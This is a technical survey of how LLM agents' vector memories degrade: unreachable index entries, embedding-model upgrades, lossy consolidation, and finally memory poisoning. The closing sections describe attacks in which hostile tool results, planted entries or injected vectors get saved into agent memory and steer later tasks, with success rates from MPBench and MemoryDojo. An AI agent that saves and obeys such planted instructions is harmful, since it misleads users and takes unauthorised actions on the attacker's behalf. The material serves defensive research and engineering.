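| Missing deliveries | Transport budget, old quote | Transport budget |
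| New quote | (not yet stored) | Pallet prices |

At the start, only the old quote links to the note on missing deliveries. In step 4, the note is a candidate link for the pallet prices, but HNSW's rule for spreading links excludes it because it is closer to the transport budget than to the pallet prices. The rule would allow a link from the transport budget to the note, but the transport budget's links aren't chosen again, because the old quote didn't link to the transport budget. The transport budget's existing link to the old quote's slot now leads to the new quote.

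The note still has an outgoing link, but no entry links to it in any layer. A search follows links only forwards, so it can find the note only by starting there. Xiao and colleagues call such an entry an unreachable point.

### How many entries disappear

Xiao and colleagues measured the effect on SIFT, a standard set of one million image descriptors. In each round, they deleted a random 5% of the entries and then reinserted them. They left out any entries that were already unreachable. After about 3,000 rounds, 3–4% of the entries were unreachable and index recall had fallen by about 3%. Widening the search did not restore the lost recall.

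This is extreme turnover, equal to replacing the whole dataset 150 times. Entries became unreachable much faster on GIST, whose vectors have 960 numbers instead of SIFT's 128. After 200 rounds, or about two full turnovers if each round replaces 1% of the data, 3–4% of GIST entries were unreachable. A team therefore can't estimate its own losses from the SIFT figure.

Xiao and colleagues also tested a backup index. Their program queries the main index for as many results as there are entries, then puts any entries missing from the results in a second, smaller index. Each query then searches both. They rebuilt the backup after every 40,000 replacements, so an entry that became unreachable just after a rebuild could stay hidden until the next one.

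### Repair under heavy turnover

Newer methods lose fewer entries, but they still lose some. Wu and colleagues deleted half of GIST's million entries and compared three ways of repairing the graph during the deletions:

| Repair method | Entries reachable before | Entries reachable after | Index recall after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolverine | 99.22% | 91.68% | 0.890 |
| IP-Vamana | 98.65% | 97.70% | 0.972 |
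| MERIT | 99.22% | 97.90% | 0.972 |

Nearly 1% of the entries were unreachable before any deletions. Even with MERIT, about 2% of the remaining half-million entries, or some 10,500, were unreachable after the deletions.

MERIT first searches with the deleted entry's embedding to find nearby entries that link to it. It joins them and the deleted entry's neighbours with a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects them all, and adds a few spare links. In the invoice example, MERIT would probably find the transport budget and connect it to the note on missing deliveries. The search can miss some incoming links, so each link carries a version number. Deleting an entry changes its version number, which invalidates every leftover link to it.

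Index recall also depends on whether deleted entries are replaced. Liu, He and Tang (2026), in *Efficient and Effective In-place Graph-based Vector Index Updates*, replaced the contents of a million-entry index over 100 rounds, and recall held up. Recall fell when they deleted half the entries without replacing them, even with a repair method that scans the whole graph. New entries add links that help keep the graph connected. An agent that clears out thousands of old memories at once may therefore damage its index more than one that replaces them steadily.

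Recall was also less stable when Liu and colleagues replaced one cluster of similar vectors with another. An agent's memory can change similarly when the agent finishes one project and starts a new one.

In some indexes, the damage is mainly in the upper layers, where each search begins. In *Mycelium-Index*, Pakhunov (2026) replaced all the entries in an experimental index, 5% at a time. Without repairs, recall fell from 0.966 to below 0.5, largely because the upper layers still led to deleted entries. With repairs, including regular rebuilding of those layers, recall ended at 0.927. This was a single test on SIFT, and the index differs from HNSW in how it assigns entries to layers.

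Index repairs can run on a fixed schedule. *When to Repair a Graph ANN Index* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026) compared repairs at fixed intervals with repairs triggered by a drop in recall on test queries. The tests used indexes of 10,000 and 20,000 entries, close to the size of one agent's memory, and changed their contents about ten times over. With the same number of repairs, the trigger gave no reliable advantage. An earlier version of the paper reported an advantage only because Mandarapu and Kunkunuru had estimated the fixed schedule's result instead of measuring it. A single repair pass recovered about half of the recall that repairs could restore.

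All these experiments used image vectors, apart from some of the speed and recall tests in *MERIT*. Nobody has measured how fast an agent's memories become unreachable as it edits them.

### Why a high average can hide one lost memory

Suppose a team tests its index with 1,000 queries and requests ten results for each. For 980 queries, the index returns all ten of the truly closest entries. The other 20 queries concern Halden Freight, and each returns nine of the ten, always missing the note on missing deliveries. The average index recall is

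(980 × 1 + 20 × 0.9) / 1,000 = 0.998

The index scores 99.8%, yet the agent never sees the note.

*Towards Robustness* (2025) proposes counting the queries whose recall reaches a chosen floor instead of averaging recall. *ANN Search* (2026) found that systems with similar average recall led a language model to produce answers of noticeably different quality. In the example, 2% of the queries fall below a floor of 0.95, which would alert the team to a problem. With a floor of 0.8, every query passes, because each of those 2% misses only one of its ten entries. Neither measure gives that entry more weight, although it matters more than the other nine.

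Real indexes show the same gap between average recall and recall on individual queries. In *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases*, Loh and Lee (2026) tuned several indexes to an average recall of 0.99 with 100 results per query. Between 5% and 19% of queries still had recall below 0.99. They also cite an index with an average recall of 0.9 that returned none of the closest entries for 4.8% of queries.

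When Loh and Lee replaced 10% of the entries five times without retuning, the share of queries with recall below 0.99 rose from 11.1% to 16.7% for hnswlib and from 7.9% to 17.5% for Quake, an index that adjusts itself to a recall target.

The choice of test queries made an even larger difference. When Loh and Lee tuned the indexes with stored vectors and then sent real queries of a different kind, such as user questions, between 51% and 99.6% of those queries fell below 0.99. Tuning with a sample of real queries lowered the share to between 4.5% and 18.7% wherever the index could reach the target average. Agents are prone to this mismatch because their memories are mostly statements, while their searches are often questions or the text of a new task. A team should therefore tune its index with the agent's actual past searches.

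Loh and Lee propose an index that gives a guarantee for each query q:

Pr[Recall(q) < τ] ≤ δ

Here τ is the required recall and δ is the accepted chance that recall falls below it. The index applies the same random rotation to all embeddings and stores a compressed code for each, with one bit per dimension. Because the rotation is random, the error of a distance estimated from these codes follows a known distribution. The index uses this distribution to discard only entries that are very unlikely to be among the closest, and it computes exact distances for the rest. Unlike HNSW, it estimates the distance to every entry, so no entry is unreachable.

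The guarantee still holds after insertions and deletions, as long as nobody chooses them knowing the rotation. A single query took about 2.5 times as long as with an HNSW index tuned to an average of 0.99. A query that fails under one rotation can keep failing until the index draws a new one.

If the team sets τ = 0.9, the guarantee allows one of ten results to be missing, and that one could be the note on missing deliveries. Only τ = 1 rules this out, except with probability δ. It is simpler to keep the few hundred most important entries in a separate collection and compare every query with all of them.

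### Why embeddings from two models do not mix

When developers switch to a better embedding model, the new model embeds the queries, but old memories still have embeddings from the previous one. The numbers in an embedding have no fixed meaning, because training places similar texts close together but doesn't determine which direction stands for which subject.

Suppose the old model embeds texts about refunds as (1, 0) and texts about shipping as (0, 1), while the new model does the reverse. Search works if the same model embeds both the entries and the query. But if the agent embeds a question about refunds with the new model and searches the old entries, the query (0, 1) has a cosine similarity of 1 with the shipping entries and 0 with the refund entries, so the agent gets the wrong memories with the highest possible score.

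Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Standardized Tolerance for Adaptive Reuse and Repair* that two models can also produce embeddings with different numbers of dimensions and different typical distances. A difference in dimensions is safer because the database will normally reject the query. If the dimensions match, the search runs without an error and returns poor results. If a program ignores entries below a fixed similarity, such as 0.8, a new model with different typical distances could cause it to exclude every relevant memory.

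The store should record the name and version of the embedding model with each index. A process that restarts during an upgrade can then embed its queries with the right model.

### Three ways to handle an upgrade

| Choice | What answers queries during the upgrade | Work | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-embed everything, then switch | The old index | Every entry, before the new model brings any benefit | New memories must go into both indexes until the switch |
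| Run two indexes | Both, with merged results | Every entry, over a longer period, plus two searches per query | Scores from the two models aren't comparable, so the program has to merge by rank |
| Translate new queries | The old index, through an adapter | A sample of entries at first | Results can be worse than with the old model |

An adapter is a small function g that converts an embedding from the new model into one that fits the old index. Vejendla (2025) tested three kinds in *Drift-Adapter*: a rotation, a simple linear map and a small neural network. To train them, Vejendla embedded 20,000 of a million entries with both models and minimised the average squared error

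(1/n) Σ |g(b) − a|²

where a is an entry's old embedding, b is its new one and n is the number of sampled entries. In the refund example, g would learn to swap the two numbers. The query (0, 1) would become (1, 0) and match the refund entries again.

On three sets of texts, the adapters recovered 95–99% of the recall that full re-embedding would give, and added less than 10 microseconds to each query. When the old model was a much simpler kind of model, the best adapter recovered only 71.5%.

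Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When the Bill Falls* that an adapter should instead be compared with the old model, because it is useful only if it beats what the agent could keep using. In one of their upgrades, the old model found 83.35% of the relevant passages and the new one 88.05%. The old model therefore reached 94.7% of the new model's recall, while a rotation reached 46.8% and the best of five kinds of adapter reached 64%. Across all the upgrades they tested, an adapter beat the old model only between two closely related models, and by a negligible margin.

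The two studies' results differ so much partly because they measured different things. Vejendla used whole documents as queries and counted how many of the new model's ten closest entries the adapter found. Zhao and colleagues counted passages that people had judged relevant to the query. Searching memory for the answer to a question is closer to the second test, so a team should try the adapter on its own questions before relying on the 95–99% figure.

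Zhao and colleagues make the broader point that reusing the old index only defers re-encoding. Whichever method the team chose, it has to embed every entry with the new model before it can retire the old index. The team can influence when it does this work and how well searches perform in the meantime.

The best way to defer the work in their tests was to let the old index nominate candidates and the new model rank them. The program embeds a candidate with the new model the first time it comes up. If each of m queries brings up K of N entries, the average share of entries with a new embedding is at most

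1 − (1 − K/N)^m

With a million entries, 50 candidates per query and 10,000 queries, this share is 39%. The true share is lower because some entries come up repeatedly. At least 61% of the memories would still have only their old embeddings, and these would be the ones the agent seldom needs. A background job has to re-embed them, or a rare but important memory could be lost when the old index is removed.

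Before switching embedding models, a team can compare the old and new models' results for the same queries. Zhao and colleagues measure the share of the new model's top results that are missing from the old model's list. If the new model returns entries A, B, C, D and E, and the old one returns A, C, F, B and G, the share is 0.4, because D and E are missing from the old list. A high share isn't necessarily bad, since the new results may be better. But the team should examine every important entry that the old model returned and the new one doesn't. Both searches should be exact, so that gaps in the indexes don't affect the comparison.

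### The cost of re-embedding a million entries

Embedding services usually charge by the token, and prices vary. At an assumed price of $0.10 per million tokens, embedding a million entries of 100 tokens each costs $10. If the entries are 500-token excerpts from conversations, it costs $50, or $500 with a model ten times as expensive.

The second index also needs space. An embedding of 768 four-byte numbers takes about 3 kilobytes, so a million embeddings take about 3 gigabytes, or 9 gigabytes with three replicas, not counting the links.

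Vejendla estimates that an adapter cuts the work of recomputing embeddings by a factor of more than 100. For a million short entries, that would save about $10, which hardly justifies the risk of worse results, so full re-embedding is the sensible choice. The case for an adapter is stronger for very large shared stores. According to Zhao and colleagues, re-embedding hundreds of millions of documents takes days of computing on specialised hardware.

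Building the new graph also takes time. Ma and colleagues tried giving each entry its new embedding while keeping all the old links. Index recall was between 75.5% and 99.4%, depending on the old model, compared with 99.8% for a newly built graph. Their method keeps only the links that still suit the new embeddings and repairs the rest. It was 5 to 45 times faster than building a new index from scratch, and in 10 of 15 upgrades its recall was within one percentage point of the new index's. It still requires a new embedding for every entry.

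All these methods need the original text. A store that has kept only embeddings can't move to a new model, except through an adapter.

### Checking the index against exact search

The most direct way to find lost memories is to compare the index with an exact search of every stored entry. For a million entries with 768 numbers each, this takes 768 million multiplications per query. A server can run a few hundred such queries in minutes. A routine check could have four steps:

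1. Run a few hundred recent searches through both the index and an exact search. Record the average recall, the lowest recall and the share of queries below a floor.
2. Take a random sample of entries and search for each one with its own stored embedding. The entry should come first, unless the store holds a duplicate.
3. Do the same for every critical entry.
4. For each critical entry, also run several realistic queries that ought to return it.

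Mandarapu and Kunkunuru stress that the exact search has to cover the entries that exist now. If the team compared the index's results with an old list of correct results, recall would appear to drop every time the agent deleted a memory. The queries in step 1 should also differ from those the team used to tune the index.

Random samples are good at detecting widespread damage. If 1% of the entries are unreachable, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one of them. But the same sample has only a 0.03% chance of including one particular entry out of a million, so the team has to test each critical entry individually.

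When a critical entry is missing from the results, comparing three ways of retrieving it shows where the fault lies:

| Fetch by identifier | Exact search | Index search | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The entry is gone, or this replica never received it |
| Works | Fails | Fails | The entry has an embedding from the wrong model or unsuitable wording, or other entries rank above it |
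| Works | Works | Fails | The index can't reach the entry, or the search is too narrow |

If only the index search fails, the team can repeat it with a much longer candidate list. An entry that then appears needs a wider search setting. An entry that stays missing is probably unreachable, and inserting it again or rebuilding the index should restore it. If the exact search fails too, rebuilding the index won't help. In that case, the team should look at the entries that took the top places, since an attacker can plant vectors that outrank genuine memories for many queries, as Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*

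In a distributed store, the check has to cover every shard and replica. Two replicas can hold the same entries but link them differently, so an agent might find a memory before a restart and miss it afterwards only because a different replica handles the query.

In Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's experiments, recall on the test queries barely predicted how far recall would fall afterwards. The team should therefore repeat the recall check after a fixed number of changes, and after every bulk deletion or change of embedding model.

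## Keeping stored memories accurate when the agent rewrites them

A search can return the right entry and still mislead the agent if the entry's text is wrong. Agents often introduce these errors themselves when they periodically rewrite their stored memories.

### Why agents consolidate

A support agent that saves every conversation soon has hundreds of entries about the same few issues. Each search returns only a handful of them, and each entry describes only one case. Consolidation replaces several entries with a shorter summary or a general lesson. In an example from *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a user corrects an agent's date format on January 5, January 12 and February 1, and the agent replaces the three records with a single preference for DD/MM/YYYY. The new entry takes less space, and the agent can apply it to documents it has never seen.

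A rewrite can also drop a condition. A rule that customers get an express replacement if they report damage within seven days may lose the word "damage", so the agent sends replacements to people who changed their minds. Shah and Kathrotia describe tests of 49 combinations of memory system and model. In 48 of them, consolidation kept a claim but dropped the limits its source had placed on using it. Labelling each stored memory with its authority stopped the resulting unauthorised actions.

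A rewrite can merge different cases, for example by combining the procedures for damaged and unwanted goods into one procedure that suits neither. It can also exaggerate a mild preference. In an illustration from *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, a user likes mildly spicy food. One summary drops "mildly", the next says the user loves very spicy food, and the agent then suggests ghost pepper wings.

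### The odds that a detail survives

Small losses compound. If each rewrite keeps a detail with probability p, independently of the others, the detail survives n rewrites with probability pⁿ. For p = 0.98 and n = 50,

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

so the detail is more likely than not to disappear, although each rewrite looks reliable on its own. An agent that consolidates every night reaches fifty rewrites in about seven weeks. For a detail to have a 95% chance of lasting that long, each rewrite would have to keep it with a probability of about 0.999.

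Real losses are less regular, because a fact can survive many rewrites and then become almost certain to be lost in the next few. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) follows a user's favourite skincare brand through 50 sessions of a summary that GPT-6 Luna kept rewriting. In session 8, the brand appeared 40% of the way through the summary. By session 30, newer material had pushed it to 93%. The next five rewrites all exceeded the word limit, so the program cut between 159 and 630 words from the end each time, and the brand disappeared.

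Rare details are also more likely to be lost than common ones, because later conversations don't repeat them. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* gives the example of an instruction never to call the production database directly, which might survive one summary but tends to vanish by the third.

Some systems lose much less than 2% per rewrite. *Remember Before You're Asked* (2026) put a memory graph of about 300 entries through 20 rounds of consolidation. Retention of rare facts and answer quality both fell by 12–13%, or about 0.7% per round. The hallucination rate among system-generated entries started high, at 27%, and was still 25% at the end.

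### From correct solutions to a harmful memory

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on consolidation. Its main tests used ARC-AGI-style puzzles, in which a model sees pairs of coloured grids and writes a program that turns each input grid into its output. The puzzles combined six ways of selecting shapes, such as the largest shape or the shapes inside a frame, with seven operations, such as recolouring, so the researchers knew which puzzles belonged together.

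One experiment used 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory. The model went through them one at a time, receiving the correct solution to each and then updating a written list of strategies. After ten rounds, it solved only 10 of the 19 (52.6%) using that list. When it consolidated all 19 solutions in a single update, it solved 18. The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but its results section gives 54% as the success rate.

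Over ten repetitions, constant rewriting was still worse than consolidating once, but by a smaller margin. GPT-5.4 averaged 55.8% with constant rewriting and 70.0% when it consolidated once, compared with 18 out of 19 (95%) for consolidating once in the original run.

The starting score of 100% probably exaggerates the fall. Some of a model's successes are lucky, so it will usually do worse on a second attempt at puzzles chosen because it solved them. A larger set of 33 puzzles gives a fairer baseline. Without memory, GPT-5.4 solved 58.5% of these on an average attempt, and solved each at least once in ten attempts. After one round of consolidation, its average was 55.1%, and it failed 11 of the puzzles on all ten attempts. After ten rounds, its average was 38.5%, and it failed 13 on all ten.

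In one run, the strategy list for the 19 puzzles shrank to a single instruction to find a frame, delete everything outside it and hollow out the shapes inside. The researchers then gave GPT-5.4 a new puzzle that only required erasing every shape of one colour. The model solved all ten test grids without the memory, but when given the memory it looked for a frame and failed on all ten.

Zhang and colleagues also let a coding agent, OpenCode, freely inspect, revise and delete its memories. The table shows the percentage of 50 puzzles it solved with each of four models.

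| Model | No memory | Best score with memory | After 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved and then declined. Measuring the decline from each model's best score somewhat exaggerates it, and GPT-5.5's early gain was only one puzzle. A more telling result is that GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both ended five puzzles below their scores without memory. Claude Sonnet 5 still ended four puzzles above its own, so a memory can get worse and remain useful.

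The same problem appeared in a simulated household, where agents find, clean, heat and move objects. A small model, GPT-5-nano, maintained the memory. In one run, it merged 50 entries into one in a single update, after which Qwen3.5-27B completed 24 of 48 tasks using the memory, down from 37. Qwen completed 19 with no memory. In another run, 38 entries remained after 200 updates, and 21 of them opened with advice about using a desk lamp to light objects, which mattered in only 8 of the 48 test tasks. The memory had lost the useful tip that an agent can cool or clean an object without first putting it inside the appliance.

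In these tests, the agent had its whole memory in the context window. A vector store that returned only the relevant entries might protect the agent from bad advice about other tasks. But it couldn't restore a condition that no entry contained any more, and a vague entry such as "use the right tool" could match many queries. A cluster of near-identical entries about desk lamps would also fill the top search results.

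### Which part of the process does the damage

To separate the possible causes, Zhang and colleagues restricted what GPT-5.4 could do when it updated its memory. They tested the model on new puzzles after 400 updates.

| How the agent kept its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No memory | 38.6% |
| It could rewrite earlier lessons | 43.2% |
| It could only add lessons, and saw the earlier ones | 50.0% |
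| It could add and delete lessons but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| It could only add lessons, and did not see the earlier ones | 70.0% |
| It kept the raw episodes, with the correct code | 76.6% |

Deleting lessons helped, but rewriting them did harm. Seeing the earlier lessons also misled the agent, because mistakes in them influenced the new ones. Hiding the earlier lessons helped when the agent handled one puzzle per memory update, but not when it handled eight.

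Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining gap between 70.0% and 76.6% to information lost when the agent first writes a lesson. Part of the gap may instead come from the format, because raw episodes described in ordinary language, without the code, scored 70.4%, almost the same as lessons the agent wrote once and never revised.

The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against repeated rewriting than against summaries. In some of the other tests, the "raw" episodes were summaries that a model had written once. Lessons also did better in some cases. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, Qwen3.5-27B completed 76% of tasks with consolidated lessons built from correct solutions and 73% with all the episode summaries.

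An automatic search for a better prompt recovered only part of the loss, raising accuracy with a damaged memory from 47.9% to 66.3%. The best prompt instructed the model to treat remembered strategies as tentative hints and ignore them if they conflicted with its own reasoning.

### Why an agent can't just keep everything

Zhang and colleagues argue that an agent can't keep raw episodes indefinitely without consolidating them, even though these results seem to favour doing so. They point out that the history grows without limit and that an agent can't easily combine lessons from separate episodes. In one of their tests, 1,200 puzzles with solutions took up about 733,000 tokens, so about 1,600 would fill a context window of a million tokens.

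A vector store eases the space problem but not the problem of outdated episodes. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which stores that only added entries did worse than no memory once earlier facts reversed. Revoking the contradicted entries kept the answers accurate. An agent therefore needs the raw record as evidence and a way to tell what is currently true.

One solution is to keep the originals beside the summaries. In *From Lossy to Verified* (2026), the model answers from retrieved summaries if they contain the answer explicitly, and otherwise starts a slower, deeper search. This saves time on easy questions, but it protects better against vague summaries than against wrong ones. A summary that wrongly states that the user loves very spicy food would never trigger the deeper search.

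Consolidating less often also helps. GPT-5.4's accuracy after 400 puzzles was 59.0% when it updated its memory every 32 puzzles, compared with 43.2% when it updated after each one. With more examples to compare, the model was better at recognizing which ones belonged together. Batches containing a single type of task also produced better memories than mixed batches. A support agent could apply both findings by consolidating once a week, with refunds and deliveries in separate batches.

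An agent can also reorganise its memory without changing the text. *Retrieval-Driven Memory Reconsolidation for Long-Term LLM Agents* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a graph in which each entry keeps its source text. After answering a question, the agent strengthens links between entries that proved useful together and weakens misleading ones. This raised accuracy modestly, by 2.01 percentage points on LoCoMo and 2.13 on LongMemEval. The system can still merge entries when they first arrive. But a later update can correct a bad link, whereas a sentence left out of a summary cannot be recovered from that summary.

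### Checking a summary before it replaces its sources

A more direct safeguard is to compare each summary with the entries it would replace. Anand, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOIR*, accept a merged entry only if it passes three tests:

- At least two of three model judges find that it preserves every fact. The judges are one small model with three different prompts, one of which tells it to hunt for a lost detail.
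- It keeps at least 45% of the content words in the originals, so that searches can still find it.
- It is no longer than 90% of the originals' combined length.

Two judges had approved a summary of some small talk, but the second test rejected it because the paraphrase had dropped words such as "kids", "work" and "research". A person might consider such a summary accurate, but a keyword search for those words would miss it. If the agent has relied heavily on one of the original entries in past answers, all three judges must agree. Otherwise, two approving judges can outvote one that has found a real omission.

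A separate model then audited 100 accepted merges on LoCoMo and found no losses, compared with 18 in 100 merges made without the tests. On a larger, more sensitive set of 1,120 questions, the agent lost the answers to 3 after checked merges and 24 after unchecked ones.

Repeated merges can still lose information even if an audit of 100 merges finds no losses. If each merge had a probability q of losing something, the chance of seeing no losses in the audit would be (1 − q)¹⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when q is 2.95%, so at 95% confidence the audit can't rule out a loss rate just below 2.95%. At that rate, fifty successive merges would have only about a 22% chance of all being lossless.

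The checked merges shortened the active memory by only 1.42%. Unchecked merges saved 1.55%, so the tests reduced the saving only slightly. LoCoMo's conversations contain little repetition to merge. A more aggressive method that also deleted entries saved 7.15%, but the audit found that 385 of the method's 615 operations lost information. Anand and colleagues also archive the originals, so total storage grows even though the searchable memory gets slightly smaller.

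None of these experiments spread the memory over several machines, which would add risks. A consolidation job that reads an outdated replica could include a withdrawn permission in a new summary, making it look current. If the original memories are on different shards, the job usually can't replace them all in one atomic write. It is safer to read at a strict consistency level, write the summary, wait for confirmation and only then mark the originals as archived. A crash partway through leaves duplicates, which are easier to repair than missing memories.

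### A drift measure and the word "not"

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* proposes a framework called Stability and Safety-Governed Memory, or SSGM. It pairs a memory that the agent can rewrite with a log of raw observations that it can only add to. The framework defines drift after T updates as

δ = 1 − sim(E(M), E(K))

where M is the current memory, K is a record of what is true, E gives the embedding of each and sim is cosine similarity. In practice, the log stands in for K.

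The measure can fail when one word reverses a sentence's meaning. Suppose the log contains the rule "Refunds need the manager's approval", with the invented embedding (6, 2, 3). All the embeddings in this example have length 7.

| Current memory | Embedding | Similarity | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds need the manager's approval | (6, 2, 3) | 49/49 = 1 | 0 |
| Refunds do not need the manager's approval | (6, 3, 2) | 48/49 = 0.98 | 0.02 |
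| A manager must sign off on every refund | (3, 2, 6) | 40/49 = 0.82 | 0.18 |

The harmless paraphrase has nine times as much drift as the reversed rule, so an alarm set at 0.1 would catch only the paraphrase. Real embeddings can do the same, because a sentence and its negation share a subject and nearly all their words. The framework's formula also compares the whole memory at once, so one reversed rule among thousands would barely change the result.

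To find outdated entries, Anand and colleagues use a program that selects pairs with a similarity of at least 0.85, then checks them for negations and other signs of conflict. Model judges decide whether the newer entry replaces the older one. The team has not yet tested this part at full scale.

SSGM also has a separate contradiction check that rejects any update that conflicts with a protected set of core facts. It would catch the added "not" if the refund rule were in that set. It would not catch a dropped condition, because "prefers aisle seats" doesn't contradict "prefers aisle seats on long flights". A strict check can also block real changes, such as a user's new address, as the paper acknowledges.

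To limit drift, SSGM periodically corrects the memory against the log. If each update adds at most ε of drift, T updates can add up to Tε. Correcting every N updates limits the drift to about Nε, however long the agent runs. For ε = 0.001, 500 updates could produce a drift of 0.5, while correcting every 25 updates would keep it to about 0.025. The proof assumes that each correction leaves only a small, fixed error. If a language model makes the corrections, that assumption needs testing, because each correction is another rewrite. The reversed refund rule, with a drift of 0.02, would also fall within the limit. SSGM is only a proposed design, and its hypotheses about drift are untested.

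### Drift in facts, procedures and goals

The SSGM paper distinguishes three kinds of drift. Semantic drift changes the stored facts, procedural drift changes how the agent works, and goal drift changes what it is trying to achieve. Researchers have measured some of these much more than others.

Drift in facts is the easiest to measure, because testers can ask for the original detail. The skincare brand, the 20 rounds of consolidation and the audited merges all provide this kind of evidence.

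The best evidence on procedures comes from Zhang and colleagues, who tested whether stored strategies still solved problems. SSGM gives a slightly different example, in which an agent finds a roundabout way to make a simple request to another program, stores it and never looks for a better one. Similarly, in a simulated online shop, one stored procedure led an agent to keep clicking through pages of results instead of buying the product. Removing that entry raised the agent's success rate.

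The evidence on goals mostly concerns lost instructions. In an experiment described in *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), researchers placed 20 project constraints in an 88-turn conversation and had a model compress it three times. The constraints included a client's ban on one database and a legal requirement about where to run the software. On average, 46% of the constraints were still correct afterward and 53% had disappeared. Without expressing any doubt, the model fell back on common defaults, such as a time limit of 100 milliseconds where the user had asked for 73. The experiment tested memory in the context window, not in a vector store.

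In SSGM, goal drift means a gradual change in the agent's aims as biases build up in its memory, which is not quite the same as losing an instruction. For example, a purchasing agent might store so many notes about late deliveries that it begins to favour speed over price, although nobody has changed its instructions. None of these experiments measured goal drift. To test for it, researchers would have to give the agent the same choices at intervals over several months and compare its answers with those of a copy that still had the original records.

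## Controlling who and what can change the memory

An agent can damage its memory by accident while rewriting it, but attackers can also change it deliberately. They can write to the database directly, for example with a stolen password, or put false content where the agent will read and save it. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, calls this "Memory and Context Poisoning" in its list for AI agents.

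The two routes need different defences. Access rules can keep someone with a stolen password out of the database, but they allow the agent's own writes no matter what the agent has just read.

### Changing the database directly

Anyone with a write key can edit a memory without involving a language model. If the store contains the rule "Never pay Halden Freight, supplier 4471", an intruder could delete it, change the supplier number or add a newer entry that lifts the ban. A check in the agent's program, such as screening text before saving it, would not run on these changes.

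Intruders can get in with a key found in published source code or a log file, or through a server that accepts internet connections without a password. If several companies share a store and each company's program has to add a filter to its own requests, one missing filter can also expose everybody's memories. It is safer for the database to apply the filter itself, based on the program's key.

An intruder can also do damage without changing existing entries. Li and colleagues added about 1% more vectors to a store, and these appeared in roughly 80% of top-ten results. In the worst case, the attack affected 94.4% of queries. A well-placed vector in the embedding space can be close to a great many unrelated queries, so the attacker doesn't need to know what users will ask.

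Copying a tenth of the stored vectors gave the attacker more than half the effect of copying them all, so backups and read-only keys need protection too. The defences that Li and colleagues tried made ordinary searches much less accurate, gave little protection, or worked against only some versions of the attack. If a store accepted only text and computed every embedding itself, attackers could no longer attach any vector they liked to any text.

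An ordinary user can sometimes change the answers other users get. Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, tested an agent that answers hospital staff's questions about patient records. All staff share its memory, so one user could plant an entry that made the agent give a colleague the wrong patient's data. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded 62% of the time when the memory was empty, but less than 7% of the time when it already held six genuine memories. The rate went back up to 38% when the agent retrieved ten memories instead of three.

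Retrieving more entries can therefore bring up planted memories as well as useful ones. This agent compared texts by their spelling instead of their embeddings, so the exact rates may not apply to a vector store. Giving each user a separate memory would have prevented the attack, but staff would no longer have benefited from each other's past queries.

### Four ways an agent writes to its own memory

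Dash and colleagues identify four "write channels" through which an agent can save hostile content. They tested these channels with their benchmark, MPBench, on OpenClaw and Hermes, two agents that ran on the model GPT-OSS-120B. The table shows how often the hostile content ended up in memory. Where it gives a range, they tested two kinds of attack.

| What starts the write | What decides the content | OpenClaw | Hermes |
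|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction in something the agent reads | The instruction itself | 18.3–67.9% | 42.7–76.0% |
| A standing rule to save relevant facts | The model's judgement | 8.3–31.7% | 64.5–73.3% |
| A full context window or the end of a session | The model, as it writes a summary | 45.1% | 85.2% |
| A completed task that looks worth repeating | The model, as it writes a reusable procedure | Not supported | 58.3% |

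The average was 34.25% for OpenClaw and 66.67% for Hermes, for an overall attack success rate of 50.46%. These rates measure only how often the agent saved the content. After the agent saved it, Dash and colleagues started a new session with a related question, and the planted memory influenced the agent 17.40% of the time in OpenClaw and 64.70% in Hermes. Multiplying the saving and influence rates for each kind of attack and averaging the results gives about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

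Hermes is more vulnerable partly because it saves more freely, and partly because it loads its memory into every session. OpenClaw reads a memory only if it searches for one. Loading important rules at every start helps an agent follow them, but it also helps the agent follow a planted rule. The agent should therefore need somebody's approval to change the part of its memory that always loads.

Hermes keeps this memory in short text files, not in a vector store. In some tests, the agent received the hostile text directly, labelled as external data, instead of finding it with a tool. The percentages are therefore less useful for a distributed store than the list of channels, which applies to any storage.

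### One hostile observation and the tasks that follow

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, followed a single piece of hostile text through long series of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, using an agent that ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. Each task was in effect a restart, because it began with an empty context window and whatever the memory system retrieved. The hostile text appeared in one tool result in the first task, and the attacker did nothing after that.

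The benchmark covers five memory systems. A-MEM keeps linked notes, Graphiti keeps a graph of entities and relations, and Mem0 keeps extracted facts. Letta keeps searchable archives and a block of memory that always loads. Memora links its extracted facts to the sessions they came from.

With A-MEM, the agent received the planted content in 89.84% of later tasks and did what the attacker wanted in 23.39% of those. The share of all later tasks affected was therefore

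0.8984 × 0.2339 ≈ 0.21

or about 21%. The next table gives the same figures for all five systems, with agents that started with an empty memory and did one kind of work. A run is one complete series of tasks, and the last column counts runs with at least one harmful action after the first task.

| Memory system | Planted content retrieved | Acted on when retrieved | Acted on in all later tasks | Runs affected |
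|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Memora | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% | 38.7% |
| Letta | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
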